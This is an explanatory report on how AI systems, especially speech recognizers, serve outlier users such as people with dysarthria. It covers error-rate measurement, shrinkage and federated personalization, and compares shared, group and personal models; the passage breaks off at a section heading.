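# Personalized versus Universal Models for Users Far from the Training Distribution

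## Outlier users and the three ways to serve them

An outlier user is someone whose inputs or preferences are rare or absent in an AI model's training data. Examples include people with speech disorders, speakers of small languages, and people whose tastes or values differ from those of most users. AI models tend to work worst for these users. To serve them better, a developer can improve the model everyone uses, train a model for the user's group, or adapt a model to the individual.

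*Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) describes one such user, a German speaker with a viral brain disease that damages the white matter. The damage impaired the speaker's motor control and caused dysarthria, a motor speech disorder that makes articulation unclear but leaves language ability intact. Human listeners must concentrate hard to understand the speaker, who still prefers speech to any other form of communication. On recordings of this speech, an unmodified version of OpenAI's speech recognizer, Whisper, had a word error rate of 128.4%.

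### How an error rate can exceed 100%

Word error rate (WER) compares the recognizer's transcript with a reference, the words that the speaker actually said. It counts the words that the recognizer substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides the sum by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Character error rate (CER) is the same measure counted in characters. Nothing limits the number of insertions, so the total number of errors can exceed N. Suppose someone says "please open the window" and the transcript reads "peace oh pen the win dough now". One of the four words is right, three are substituted, and three extra words are inserted. Six errors over four words is a word error rate of 150%.

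Disordered speech tends to make recognizers insert words the speaker didn't say. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) found that many insertions in the transcripts of people who stutter come from single repeated syllables, which the recognizer writes down as whole words. Other insertions have little to do with what the speaker said. Whisper generates text piece by piece, each piece depending partly on the text before it, and it can get stuck repeating a phrase. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) counted 51,797 words inserted by a small version of Whisper on recordings with 30% of the signal masked, and 86% of them came from such loops.

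Software settings also affect these error rates. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) first measured a CER of 103.57% for the small Whisper on dysarthric speech. The software had allowed up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for clips averaging 2.4 seconds, which left ample room for loops. Repetition control and a limit scaled to the length of the clip lowered the CER by 26 points, to about 78%, but a recognizer with that error rate is still useless. Looping may also account for some of the German speaker's 128.4%.

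Researchers also differ in how they average. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2026) tested eight commercial systems in September 2025 on eight speakers with dysarthria. One system, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence, a WER of roughly 50,000%. To keep one such sentence from dominating the average, they capped each sentence's WER at 100%. On that scale, Whisper's WER was 1.6% for mild dysarthria, 17.7% for moderate and 52.9% for severe. The last figure is not comparable with the uncapped 128.4%, because a capped average cannot exceed 100%. The increase with severity is more useful, since it suggests that a person with mild dysarthria may hardly be an outlier, at least when reading sentences of three words or more into a head-mounted microphone, as in this benchmark.

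### Why training on average error neglects rare users

Dysarthria affects an estimated 170 people in 100,000, according to Alsayegh and Masood. Training data that matched the population would therefore contain about 0.17% dysarthric speech, spread across every cause and severity.

Such a small share has little influence because developers usually adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to minimize the average error over all training examples. This is true even if the rare group has a larger share. Suppose 1% of the recordings come from a rare group with an error rate of 60%, and the other 99% come from typical speakers with an error rate of 5%. The average is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 60 = 5.55%. Halving the rare group's error would lower the average to 5.25%, but so would cutting the majority's error from 5% to 4.7%, which no typical speaker would notice. Training would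 even favor a change that lowered the majority's error to 4.6% and raised the rare group's to 90%, because the average would still fall to 5.45%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, write this out for the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the weights. If a dataset of n examples contains n_g from group g, then

∇R = Σ (n_g / n) ∇R_g

where R is the average error overall and R_g the average error within group g. Each group pulls on the weights in proportion to its share of the data. Their own case is a model that grades short science answers by Californian eighth-graders. Students still learning English who earned the top score wrote less than 1% of the answers. In the human grades these students' group already received the top score less often than other students, and the model widened that gap by between 3.4% and 9.0% on all five test questions. The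 effect is small in absolute terms, around one percentage point, but it was consistent over repeated training runs.

The imbalance can also grow as the model is retrained. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, point out that people whom a system serves badly tend to stop using it, and then supply no data for the next version. In their simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and nearly equal accuracy. Chance fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, retraining then favored the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

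One proposal is to minimize the worst error over a range of possible user mixtures instead of the error on the actual mixture. To protect a group that makes up a share α of users, the range needs a radius of (1/α − 1)², which is 1 for a group of half the users and 9,801 for a group of 1%. With a radius that large, training concentrates on the examples with the highest error, which will include badly labelled recordings. The method therefore suits sizeable minorities better than very rare users.

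Developers cannot predict from a group's share of the training data alone whether a model will serve it badly. The gradient argument applies when groups push the model's weights in different directions, but a rare group benefits from everyone else's data when they all push the same way. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that the usual explanations of when a subgroup's share matters do not match experimental results, and tied the effect instead to how separable the subgroups are in the model's internal representations.

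### General, group and personal models

A general model, also called universal in the literature, uses the same weights for everyone. A group model is one that developers train or tune for one population, such as people with dysarthria or speakers of one language. A personal model has weights tuned on one person's data. In-context adaptation personalizes a model by adding examples or facts about the user to its input, without changing the weights.

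| Approach | What differs between users | What the user provides | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Nothing | Nothing, provided that similar people have contributed data | Finds rare data, then trains and tests one model |
| Group model | Weights, by group | Enough information to identify the group, such as a language or a diagnosis | Pools the group's data; trains and tests one model per group |
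| Personal model | Weights, by person | Recordings, writing or ratings, sometimes many hours' worth | Trains, stores and tests a version for each person |
| In-context adaptation | The input only | A few examples or facts | Stores them and fits them into the input at each request |

The general model requires the least from the user. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) surveys ways to train models on many people's devices without collecting their data in one place. It gives two reasons to prefer a single model even where individual ones are feasible. A single model can serve people who have no data to offer, and staff can check it by hand before release.

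Group models depend on the group being reasonably uniform, and a shared label does not guarantee that. Of the speakers Alsayegh and Masood list as severe, one man had an average error of 49.3% across the eight systems and another had 77.5%. For preferences, there is often no label at all. *PROPER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) learns the groups during training. It trains a language model in three stages, for the population, the group and the user. Each stage keeps the earlier ones fixed and learns only what they missed.

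A personal model needs the most data from the user, and the people who need one are often those who find it hardest to provide. The German speaker recorded 92 hours at home, with considerable effort and long breaks, though 1.4 hours had already brought the error rate down to 15.8%. Text can be scarce too. In the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues use, the average user has about 48,000 tokens of history, while the whole task has more than a million. The most active 10% of users supply 85% of the data, so most people have far less than the average. A model trained on so little text may overfit to accidents of one person's record. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists overfitting as a practical limit of training for individual users, along with scarce data and the need for far more computation than prompting.

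In-context adaptation avoids the training, but input space is limited, so a long history must be summarized or only partly included, which loses detail. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that prompts can steer a model's surface behavior but do not easily change how it reasons. It predicts that a mixture will work best, with prompts for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences. *APM* (2026), a test of how well language models adapt their style, lists some methods between the two that compress a user's history into a set of numbers and feed these to an unchanged model.

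### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers usually make group and personal models by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a complete new copy of the model. One copy of a speech recognizer is easy to store, but separate copies of a large language model for many users take up a lot of space. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fine-tuned copies would need 35 terabytes.

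Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, is now the commonest kind of adapter: a small set of added weights that developers train while the original model stays frozen. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. Where the original model multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀, the adapted model computes

h = W₀x + BAx

with B a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. If W₀ measures 4096 by 4096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, all of which full fine-tuning would adjust. With a rank of 8, A measures 8 by 4096 and B 4096 by 8. Together they contain 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in the original. The price is a restriction on what can change. A squeezes the 4,096 input values down to eight, B spreads those eight back out over 4,096 outputs, and the whole correction has to pass through that bottleneck.

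B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the original model. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original. For personal models, keeping BA separate is often more convenient. As Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains, one server can then hold the base model and many adapters in memory and answer requests for different adapters in the same batch. In the GPT-3 example, each adapter takes 35 megabytes, so a hundred of them plus the base model need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full models.

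Whether the bottleneck reduces accuracy depends on how much there is to learn. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning of language models on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. They also found that adapters confined to the model's attention layers, as in the original LoRA experiments, did worse than adapters on the other large matrices. For the German speaker, rank-8 LoRA did clearly worse than full fine-tuning on the same recordings. Huber and colleagues suspect that speech so unlike the original training data requires more change than the adapter could hold. Even with equal scores, the two methods would not be interchangeable, because Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that they alter the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways.

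### Different inputs and different wishes

Outlier users can have unusual inputs or want unusual outputs, and the remedies differ. The German speaker produces unusual sounds, but the correct transcript of a sentence is the same as for anyone else. A chatbot user may type the same question as everyone else but want a blunt, two-line answer.

In the terms of *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, x is the input and y is the right output. When users have different inputs, P(x) varies from person to person, but P(y | x), the rule that maps input to output, is the same for everyone. A single model that learns this rule may be appropriate. When users want different outputs for the same input, P(y | x) itself varies, and some form of personalization may be essential.

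*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) illustrates differing wishes with one user who labels a picture "like" and another who labels the same picture "dislike". If 99 people in 100 like the picture, a model given only the picture is most accurate when it always predicts "like", which makes it always wrong about the hundredth person. Neither more data nor a larger model helps, whereas more recordings of dysarthric speech can improve a shared recognizer.

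Information about who is looking at the picture does help. Once the input includes the user's past ratings, the two users no longer present the same x, and one set of weights can give each the right answer. In-context adaptation works this way, by turning a difference in what users want into a difference in inputs. Speech recognition sometimes needs information about the user too. If one speaker's "pat" sounds just like another's "bat", the same audio has two correct transcripts, and the recognizer needs information about who is speaking to choose between them.

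Measurement also differs, because a developer can score a transcript against a reference without asking the speaker's opinion. The score is crude, since WER penalizes "medication" for "medicine" as heavily as "medication" for "celebration", but the reference does not depend on what the user thinks of the result. Some wishes can be checked in a similar way. If a user has stated a nut allergy, anyone can see whether a suggested recipe contains nuts. For tone, emphasis or judgement, there is usually no reference because, as *APM* notes, users read an assistant's answers and do not write model answers of their own.

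That often leaves the user's approval as the only signal, through a rating, a choice between two answers or the decision to keep using the product. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict approval from many people's choices, which favors the majority's taste. Training it on one person's choices would favor that person's taste instead. Approval is also weaker evidence than a reference transcript, because people approve of answers that agree with them as well as answers that are right, and the rating looks the same in both cases.

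## When to rely on one user's data and when to pool it

A user's own data describes the right person, but there is rarely much of it, so estimates have high variance and would change with another few observations. Pooling data from many users reduces the variance but introduces bias, because the pooled average may not fit the person, and collecting more pooled data does not remove that error. Choosing between a general, a group and a personal model largely means trading variance against bias.

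### A model with one number per user

Suppose a chatbot developer wants to estimate how long each user likes answers to be, on a scale where the population mean is 0. One user's true value is a distance d from the mean. The developer has n observations of this user, scattered around the true value with variance s².

The average of the user's own observations has an expected squared error of s²/n. Alternatively, the developer could use the population mean for everyone. With enough users that mean has almost no sampling error, so only the bias is left, and the squared error is d². The two errors are equal when

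n = s² / d²

With s² = 1, a user at d = 0.2 must supply 25 observations before their own average is as good as the population mean, while a user at d = 1 needs only one. Outlier users therefore gain the most from personal data and need the fewest observations, unless their data is much noisier than other people's.

A compromise often beats both estimates. The developer takes a weighted average of the two, which statisticians call shrinkage because it pulls each user's own average toward the population mean. If users' true values vary with variance t², the weight on the user's own data that gives the lowest average error over the population is

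w = n·t² / (n·t² + s²)

The weight approaches 1 as n grows, and it is also higher when users differ more from one another. For a user at distance d, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)²·d² + w²·s²/n

where the left-hand term is the remaining bias and the right-hand term is the remaining noise. With s² = 1, t² = 0.04 and n = 10, w is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. The table compares a typical user, one standard deviation from the mean, with an outlier five standard deviations away. Its last row anticipates a remedy described below.

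| Estimate | Typical user (d = 0.2) | Outlier (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| User's own average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Population mean | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Shrinkage | 0.029 | 0.52 |
| Shrinkage that moves the user's own average by at most 0.4 | 0.033 | 0.24 |

Shrinkage is the best choice for the typical user, but it gives the outlier five times the error of averaging their own ten observations. It does worse than the user's own average once d² exceeds 2t² + s²/n. Here the threshold is a distance of about 0.42, a little over two standard deviations, and about 3% of users would fall beyond it if their values followed a normal curve. More data helps only slowly. After 100 observations, the outlier's own average has an error of 0.01, while shrinkage still has an error of 0.046.

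The problem is using the same weight for everyone. If the developer knew d, the best weight on the outlier's own data would be d²/(d² + s²/n), or 0.91, and the error would fall to 0.091, slightly below the 0.10 from personal data alone. *Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) shows that, when estimating a single number, mixing in some positive amount of the global model always lowers the expected error, as long as the local model has any variance. For an outlier, both the right amount and the gain are small, and the developer has to estimate d from the same scarce observations.

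### Protecting outliers from the average

The remedy in the table's last row is to limit how far shrinkage may move any one person's estimate. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, call this a limited translation estimator and test it on baseball data. They used the batting averages (hits divided by official at bats) of 18 players after 45 at bats in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. Shrinkage put a weight of only 0.21 on a player's own record, and its total squared error was less than a third of the error from using the players' own averages.

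They had included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, to test the method on an extreme case. Clemente had hit .400 so far and went on to hit .346. Shrinkage predicted .290, which was no better than repeating the .400. Limiting the shrinkage gave a prediction of .351 or .334, depending on how tight the limit was.

The same limit worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, who batted .178 at first and .316 afterward. Shrinkage raised his predicted average to .244, but the tighter limit held it at .218. Clemente was an outlier and Munson had only had a bad start, but 45 at bats were too few to distinguish the two cases. Information from outside the sample, Clemente's record in earlier years, did distinguish him. A diagnosis or a stated preference could likewise identify an outlier user.

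The limit gives up little of the average reduction in error from shrinkage. With 18 players, shrinkage can give a single player up to 4.6 times the expected squared error of their own average. The tighter limit lowers this to about 1.5 times and keeps 80% of the overall reduction in error. Even without the limit, a player's expected error is bounded because Efron and Morris estimated the spread of talent from the same 18 players. An extreme player widens the estimated spread, which weakens the shrinkage for everyone. When the spread is fixed in advance, as Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester assume in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (2008), the error of shrinkage keeps growing with distance from the mean, whereas the error of the limited version levels off.

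Another remedy is to change the assumption about how users vary. If true values follow a normal curve, no rule has a lower average error than shrinkage with weight w, but only about one user in 1.7 million would be as far out as the outlier in the table. A heavier-tailed distribution allows for more such people. Suppose that 99% of users vary with variance 0.04 as before, and the other 1% with variance 1. The best weight now depends on the user's observations. A user whose ten observations average 0.4 gets a weight of 0.29 on their own data, almost the same as before. At an average of 1.0 the weight is 0.33, and at 1.5 it is 0.78. The weight rises sharply once the average is too extreme to be likely from a typical user with noisy observations, but the outlier in the table would often fall short of that point. The developer can also estimate the shape of the distribution from all the users'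 data together, using methods Efron discussed in 2019.

Both remedies make shrinkage less harmful, but neither can do much better for a real outlier than that person's own data. Pooling data from similar users can be much more accurate. Suppose the outlier belongs to a group of 20 users whose true values average 0.9, with ten observations each. The group's average has a squared bias of 0.01 for this user and a variance of 1/200, so its mean squared error is 0.015, compared with 0.10 for the user's own average. This is the statistical case for group models, but it holds only if the group exists and the developer can find it.

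### Results from federated learning

Researchers in federated learning, which trains models across many people's devices, have worked out similar results for models with many weights. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a phone keyboard completing "I live in the state of", where a single model would suggest the same state to everyone.

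They bound how much worse a trained model is for a user than the best model of its type. With n examples from the user and N from everybody, and leaving out constants, the bounds are

local model: √(C/n)

global model: √(C/N) + D

C measures how flexible the model is. D, the discrepancy, serves as the bias term. It is the largest possible difference, across all models of this type, between a model's error on the user's data and its error on the pooled data. For a keyboard, n is in the hundreds and C in the millions, so the local bound guarantees nothing. Mansour and colleagues conclude that the global model usually, but not always, does better in practice.

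Their three approaches lie between the two extremes:

- **User clustering** trains a few models at once. The algorithm assigns each user to whichever model makes the fewest errors on that user's data, retrains each model on its users, and repeats.
- **Data interpolation** trains a model for each user on a weighted mixture of their own data and a sample of everyone else's.
- **Model interpolation** trains a local and a global model and takes a weighted average of their predictions, much as shrinkage does with two estimates.

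In a simulation, clustering did best when users had very little data, and model interpolation did best when they had a lot. On real handwriting from 2,500 people, one global model recognized 84.3% of characters, and a pair of cluster models recognized 89.1%. Adapting the global model to each writer, through fine-tuning or either kind of interpolation, gave about 90%. These figures are averages over writers, so they don't show how well the models worked for people with the most unusual handwriting. The theoretical guarantees for clustering and model interpolation are also averages over users.

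In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) asked when intermediate methods are necessary. They measure how much users differ by R², the average squared distance between each user's ideal weights and the mean of those weights. If R² is below a threshold proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples per user, a single global model is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case guarantee, apart from constant factors. Above the threshold, purely local training is minimax optimal in the same sense. This threshold is the population-level equivalent of the crossing point d² = s²/n for one user. A developer can choose between the two models without knowing R² by training both, testing them and keeping the better one.

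The paper acknowledges that constant factors matter in practice. In the one-number model, even the ideal mixture can at most halve the error of the better extreme, so the theorem does not distinguish between errors of 0.04 and 0.029. The published version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), uses the phrase "approximate alternative". It adds that training a global model and then fine-tuning it for each user is also minimax optimal under some further conditions.

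The choice of average matters more for outliers, because an average over all users can hide one user's large error. If 999 users are exactly at the mean and one is at d = 1, R² is about 0.001, far below the threshold for ten observations each. A global model is then near-optimal on average, but the one unusual user gets an error of 1.0. The theorem's version for individual users requires every user to be within distance R of the center, so it covers the outlier only if R is large. A developer who wants to protect such users has to compare the two models for each user separately.

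More recent methods use the data to determine how much to pool for each user, and with whom. *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Fermanian, Le Bars and Bellet, 2026) trains a model for one target user on a weighted mixture of everyone's data. The mixture helps only if it resembles the target's true distribution more closely than the target's own small sample does. Finding good weights is feasible because, with complex data, it is often easier to tell whether two users are alike than to describe either of them precisely. A user who resembles nobody ends up with roughly the same error as from training on their own data alone.

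The researchers tested this on 100 simulated users with ten examples each, in two groups with opposite tendencies. Sharing data within a group helped when its members were similar but did harm once their differences passed a certain point, even for a comparison method that was given the correct group memberships. The adaptive method reduced its sharing at about the same point. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* describes a related limit on serving many users with a few models. Part of the error comes from finite data and part from gaps in coverage. The bound on those gaps depends on how badly one user's ideal model can perform for another user.

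### When group attributes make predictions worse

A developer can also personalize a model by giving it facts about the user's group, such as age and sex. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show that this can worsen the model's performance for whole groups even while its average performance improves.

One example is a model that screens for sleep apnea. Adding age group and sex lowered its overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error fell from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30, but rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Similar harms appeared on test data.

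A constructed case with 101 people shows how adding personal attributes to a model can harm a group. All 25 young men and all 25 old women have a condition, while none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. Without age and sex, the best model predicts that nobody has the condition and makes 50 errors. A simple model with both attributes adds one adjustment for being young and another for being female. These adjustments can get three of the groups right but not all four, so the best such model makes 24 errors, all on the young women, whom the first model classified correctly. Training selects this model because it makes less than half as many errors overall. Harm can also arise when developers choose between candidate models by overall accuracy, which favors the larger group.

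Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two minimum conditions for personalized models. Each group should do at least as well with the personalized model as with a generic one, and at least as well with its own predictions as with those meant for another group. On four of six datasets, the usual setup for clinical models produced a statistically significant violation for at least one group.

The simplest remedy is to use the generic model's predictions for the harmed group. A separate model for the group sometimes does much better. Compared with a generic model for predicting deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, a model that also used sex and race had an error 2.7 percentage points higher for Black men, while a model trained only on Black men had an error 15.6 points lower. But on another dataset, separate models increased the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%. A separate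 model removes the bias from other groups' data but has fewer examples to learn from. No technique avoided harm on every dataset.

Checking for harm also requires data. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) calculates how reliably any test can show whether personalization benefits every group. With 100 people, one yes-or-no attribute and a hoped-for accuracy gain of one percentage point, every possible test has a worst-case error probability above 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also reports an experiment predicting which of 13,337 hospital patients would stay longer than three days. Adding age and race lowered the error by 0.26 points overall but appeared to raise it by 2.2 points for the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. Even this dataset was too small to test reliably whether every group gained at least 0.2 points. A developer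 may therefore be unable to show that personalization helps rare groups. A single user with thousands of recordings can be easier to test than a group of a few dozen people with one recording each.

### Why pooling can help distant users

In the one-number model, other people's data is useful only if their values are close to the user's. But neural networks have many weights, and much of what they learn may apply to everyone, such as the shapes of pen strokes or the order of words in a sentence. Two users can want very different outputs and still benefit from the same internal features. The usefulness of other people's data therefore depends on how much of the task cannot be learned from it, and that part may be far smaller than the difference in the users' behavior. The theorem of Chen and colleagues does not show how small it is, because the theorem assumes a loss function with a single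 minimum, which neural networks generally lack.

In one of Fermanian and colleagues' simulations, the benefit of pooling depended on the size of the network. The simulation had 100 users with 20 examples each. The users fell into three groups with different inputs, but the same rule linked inputs to outputs for everyone. Small networks did better when trained on one user's data than on everyone's, because they could not represent all three groups at once. Pooling became more useful as the networks grew, and the largest pooled network was nearly as accurate as one trained only on the user's own group. The formulas for d, s² and t² do not include model size.

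However, size cannot resolve a conflict over outputs, such as when one user likes a picture and another dislikes it, so the model needs information about the user. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) tests a shared model that also receives a short statistical summary of each user's data. Over 97 test configurations, it matched a comparison method that was given the true groups. Its performance also held up when each user had one-twentieth as much data, while the seven other methods got worse. A shared model can thus use features learned from pooled data and still adapt to each user, as long as the summary captures what makes that user different.

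The German speaker with dysarthria shows the same effect outside a simulation. The unmodified Whisper did very badly on this speaker, but fine-tuning on 1.4 hours of recordings removed most of the errors. That is far too little speech to train a large recognizer from scratch, so most of the adapted model's information about German must have come from people who sound nothing like the speaker, even though training on their speech alone had seemed useless for this speaker.

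## Adding disordered speech to a shared recognizer

A general recognizer can learn disordered speech the same way it learned typical speech, from recordings with correct transcripts. The developer adds these recordings to the training data and decides how often to use them in training. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), researchers at Google, tested this in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (ASR is automatic speech recognition).

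The goal was a recognizer that works without any effort from the user. A personal model requires recordings from the user, who may have to record again if the model becomes less accurate over time.

### Changing the training mix

The experiment used Google's Universal Speech Model, which has two billion weights and covers more than 100 languages. Its original training data did not represent disordered speech. The model learns first from a large amount of audio without transcripts, and then from about 100,000 hours of audio with transcripts. Tobin and colleagues took the model as it was after the first stage and repeated the second stage with disordered speech added to the data.

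The extra data came from Project Euphonia, Google's collection of set phrases spoken by people with many kinds of speech disorder. The researchers reserved 199 speakers for testing. They removed those speakers' recordings from the training set, along with anyone else's recordings of the test phrases. This excluded about 18% of the collection, but it meant that the test measured how well the model recognized new phrases from new speakers. The remaining training set contained 1,158 hours from 1,246 speakers, or about 1% of all the transcribed speech.

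Training samples examples from many datasets, each with its own weight. These weights replace the population shares in the gradient, so a rare group's influence depends on how often its recordings are sampled rather than how many there are. The researchers kept the original datasets in the same proportions and gave the disordered-speech dataset a weight between 0.001 and 10. If the original weights add up to 1, a weight of 0.1 makes disordered speech about 9% of the examples, and a weight of 10 makes it about 91%.

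The table shows the resulting word error rates in percent. Speech-language pathologists had rated the severity of each speaker's disorder. The typical speech comes from a separate test with different material, so its column can't be compared with the others.

| Weight of disordered speech | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Typical US English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no added data) | 10.7 | 29.5 | 48.1 | 13.5 |
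| 0.001 | 9.7 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.01 | 8.2 | 21.9 | 35.2 | 13.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 19.6 | 31.3 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 23.1 | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 15.1 | 29.8 | 42.6 | 13.6 |

At the best weight, 0.1, the error rate fell by about a third at every level of severity. Speakers with severe disorders had 17 fewer errors per 100 words, but their error rate was still higher than the rate for speakers with moderate disorders had been before the change.

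At this weight, recognition did not get worse for typical speakers in tests on US English, 18 other languages, and audiobooks. The same sound rarely needs different transcripts in disordered and typical speech, and the model was evidently large enough to learn both. The training data also did not label recordings as disordered or typical, so people can use such a model without disclosing a diagnosis, or even having one.

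Weighting the disordered speech too heavily did harm, mostly to the people the data was meant to help. At a weight of 10, speakers with mildly disordered speech had more errors than with no added data, while typical speech was hardly affected. The model had therefore not forgotten typical speech. More likely, it overfitted to the voices and phrases in the 1,158 hours, which were now repeated many times in training.

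These recordings are all of set phrases, and people speak faster and less precisely in conversation. So the researchers also tested the model on more than 1,500 spontaneous utterances from 29 people with disordered speech. The error rate fell by 26% on these utterances, compared with 33% on the set phrases.

### The gap to personal models

Tobin and colleagues also report that their shared model closed 64% of the gap between the unmodified recognizer and personal models. They calculated this from 1,134 recordings for which they had results from both kinds of model. The personal models, however, used a much smaller and older type of recognizer.

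| Recognizer | Unmodified | Shared, tuned with disordered speech | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (2 billion weights) | 28.8% | 17.5% | Not tested |
| Small (140 million weights) | 38.2% | 26.4% | 11.3% |

The 64% is (28.8 − 17.5) / (28.8 − 11.3), which combines two error rates from the large recognizer with one from the small. Within the small recognizer, the shared model closed (38.2 − 26.4) / (38.2 − 11.3), or 44%, of the gap. The corresponding figure for the large recognizer depends on the error rate of a personalized version, which nobody measured but which would probably have been below 11.3%. If it had been 8%, for example, the shared model would have closed 54% of the gap.

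For someone choosing between the two systems Google actually had, the relevant comparison is an error rate of 17.5% for the shared model against 11.3% for the personal models. The shared model made about one and a half times as many errors but required no recordings from the user. Tobin and colleagues conclude that it may be good enough for many people with milder disorders, while people who have severe disorders, or who need high accuracy in a field such as medicine, may still be better off with a personal model.

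The table also shows how much a better general model can do without training on disordered speech. The unmodified large recognizer had an error rate of 28.8%, not far from the 26.4% that the small one reached after training on the Euphonia recordings.

### The first public challenge

Google cannot share the Euphonia recordings because the participants did not consent to sharing. For years, the largest public English collection suitable for repeatable tests contained only 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, now collects recordings and shares them with researchers who sign a data agreement.

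*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the project held on this data in 2025. The dataset had about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The organizers assigned 369 speakers to training, 55 to development and 100 to two hidden test sets, with no speaker in more than one set. They scored only test sentences whose text did not occur in the training data. On the second test set, which decided the ranking, this left 8,043 of 17,752 recordings.

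Two rules made the scores more lenient than a plain word error rate. The organizers capped the error rate of each recording at 100%. They also compared each transcript with two references, one with the speaker's repetitions and self-corrections and one without, and counted the lower error.

The baseline, unmodified Whisper, had an error rate of 17.82%. Of the 22 teams, 12 beat it, and the best reached 8.11%. According to the Speech Accessibility Project, the winners came from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, and their leader called their method simple. They fine-tuned Parakeet, a public recognizer from NVIDIA, cut long recordings into sentences, and averaged the weights of several saved versions of the model. The other leading teams that Zheng and colleagues describe also fine-tuned either Parakeet or Whisper. With 290 hours of training data, a public model could make less than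 half as many errors as the baseline on speakers who were not in that data.

The organizers also scored how much of the meaning each transcript preserved. For "how do you spell exercise", the transcript "how do you feel exercise" has a word error rate of 20% and a meaning score of 42%, while "how to spell exercise" has a word error rate of 40% but a meaning score of 90%. Such cases matter to users, but they hardly affected the ranking because the two scores were very strongly correlated across systems.

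The 8.11% error rate mostly reflects results for people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied 76% of the test speech by duration. The Speech Accessibility Project recruited only people with Parkinson's until November 2023, according to its *FAQ on using our data*. The test set had too few speakers with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for separate results, but enough with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Whisper's error rate was roughly 17% for both Parkinson's and ALS. The five best systems averaged 10.06% for Parkinson's and 7.36% for ALS, so the improvement was larger for ALS, the smaller group.

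Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test varied less than those with Parkinson's. With the winning system, the standard deviation of the error rate across speakers was 14 points for Parkinson's and 3.3 for ALS. Some people with Parkinson's were therefore still outliers for a model tuned mainly on speech from others with the same diagnosis.

### General models and group models

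The competition's systems differ from Google's shared model in that the teams fine-tuned them on disordered speech and the organizers did not test them on typical speech. The results therefore do not show how well the tuned models still work for everyone else, and the models are best regarded as group models. A company that wanted to use one would have to identify which customers should get it, or first check that it could replace the general model.

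Microsoft used the same source of data to improve Azure AI Speech, a general service it sells to other companies. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reports that the service's accuracy improved by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability.

A developer can also keep typical speech in the training data while fine-tuning. *Normal-Anchored First-Order Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning based Whisper Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for people with a cleft lip and palate, to reduce both overfitting and the gap between typical and disordered speech. In the best setup on one of its two datasets, the model adapted from typical speech to a mixture of typical, mild and moderate speech. Its word error rate was 4.40% for typical speakers, 5.53% for mild, 16.14% for moderate and 52.07% for severe. The model is almost as accurate for mild speakers as for typical ones, but it is still of little use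 for severe speakers, whose speech was not in that mixture.

### The second challenge and results by severity

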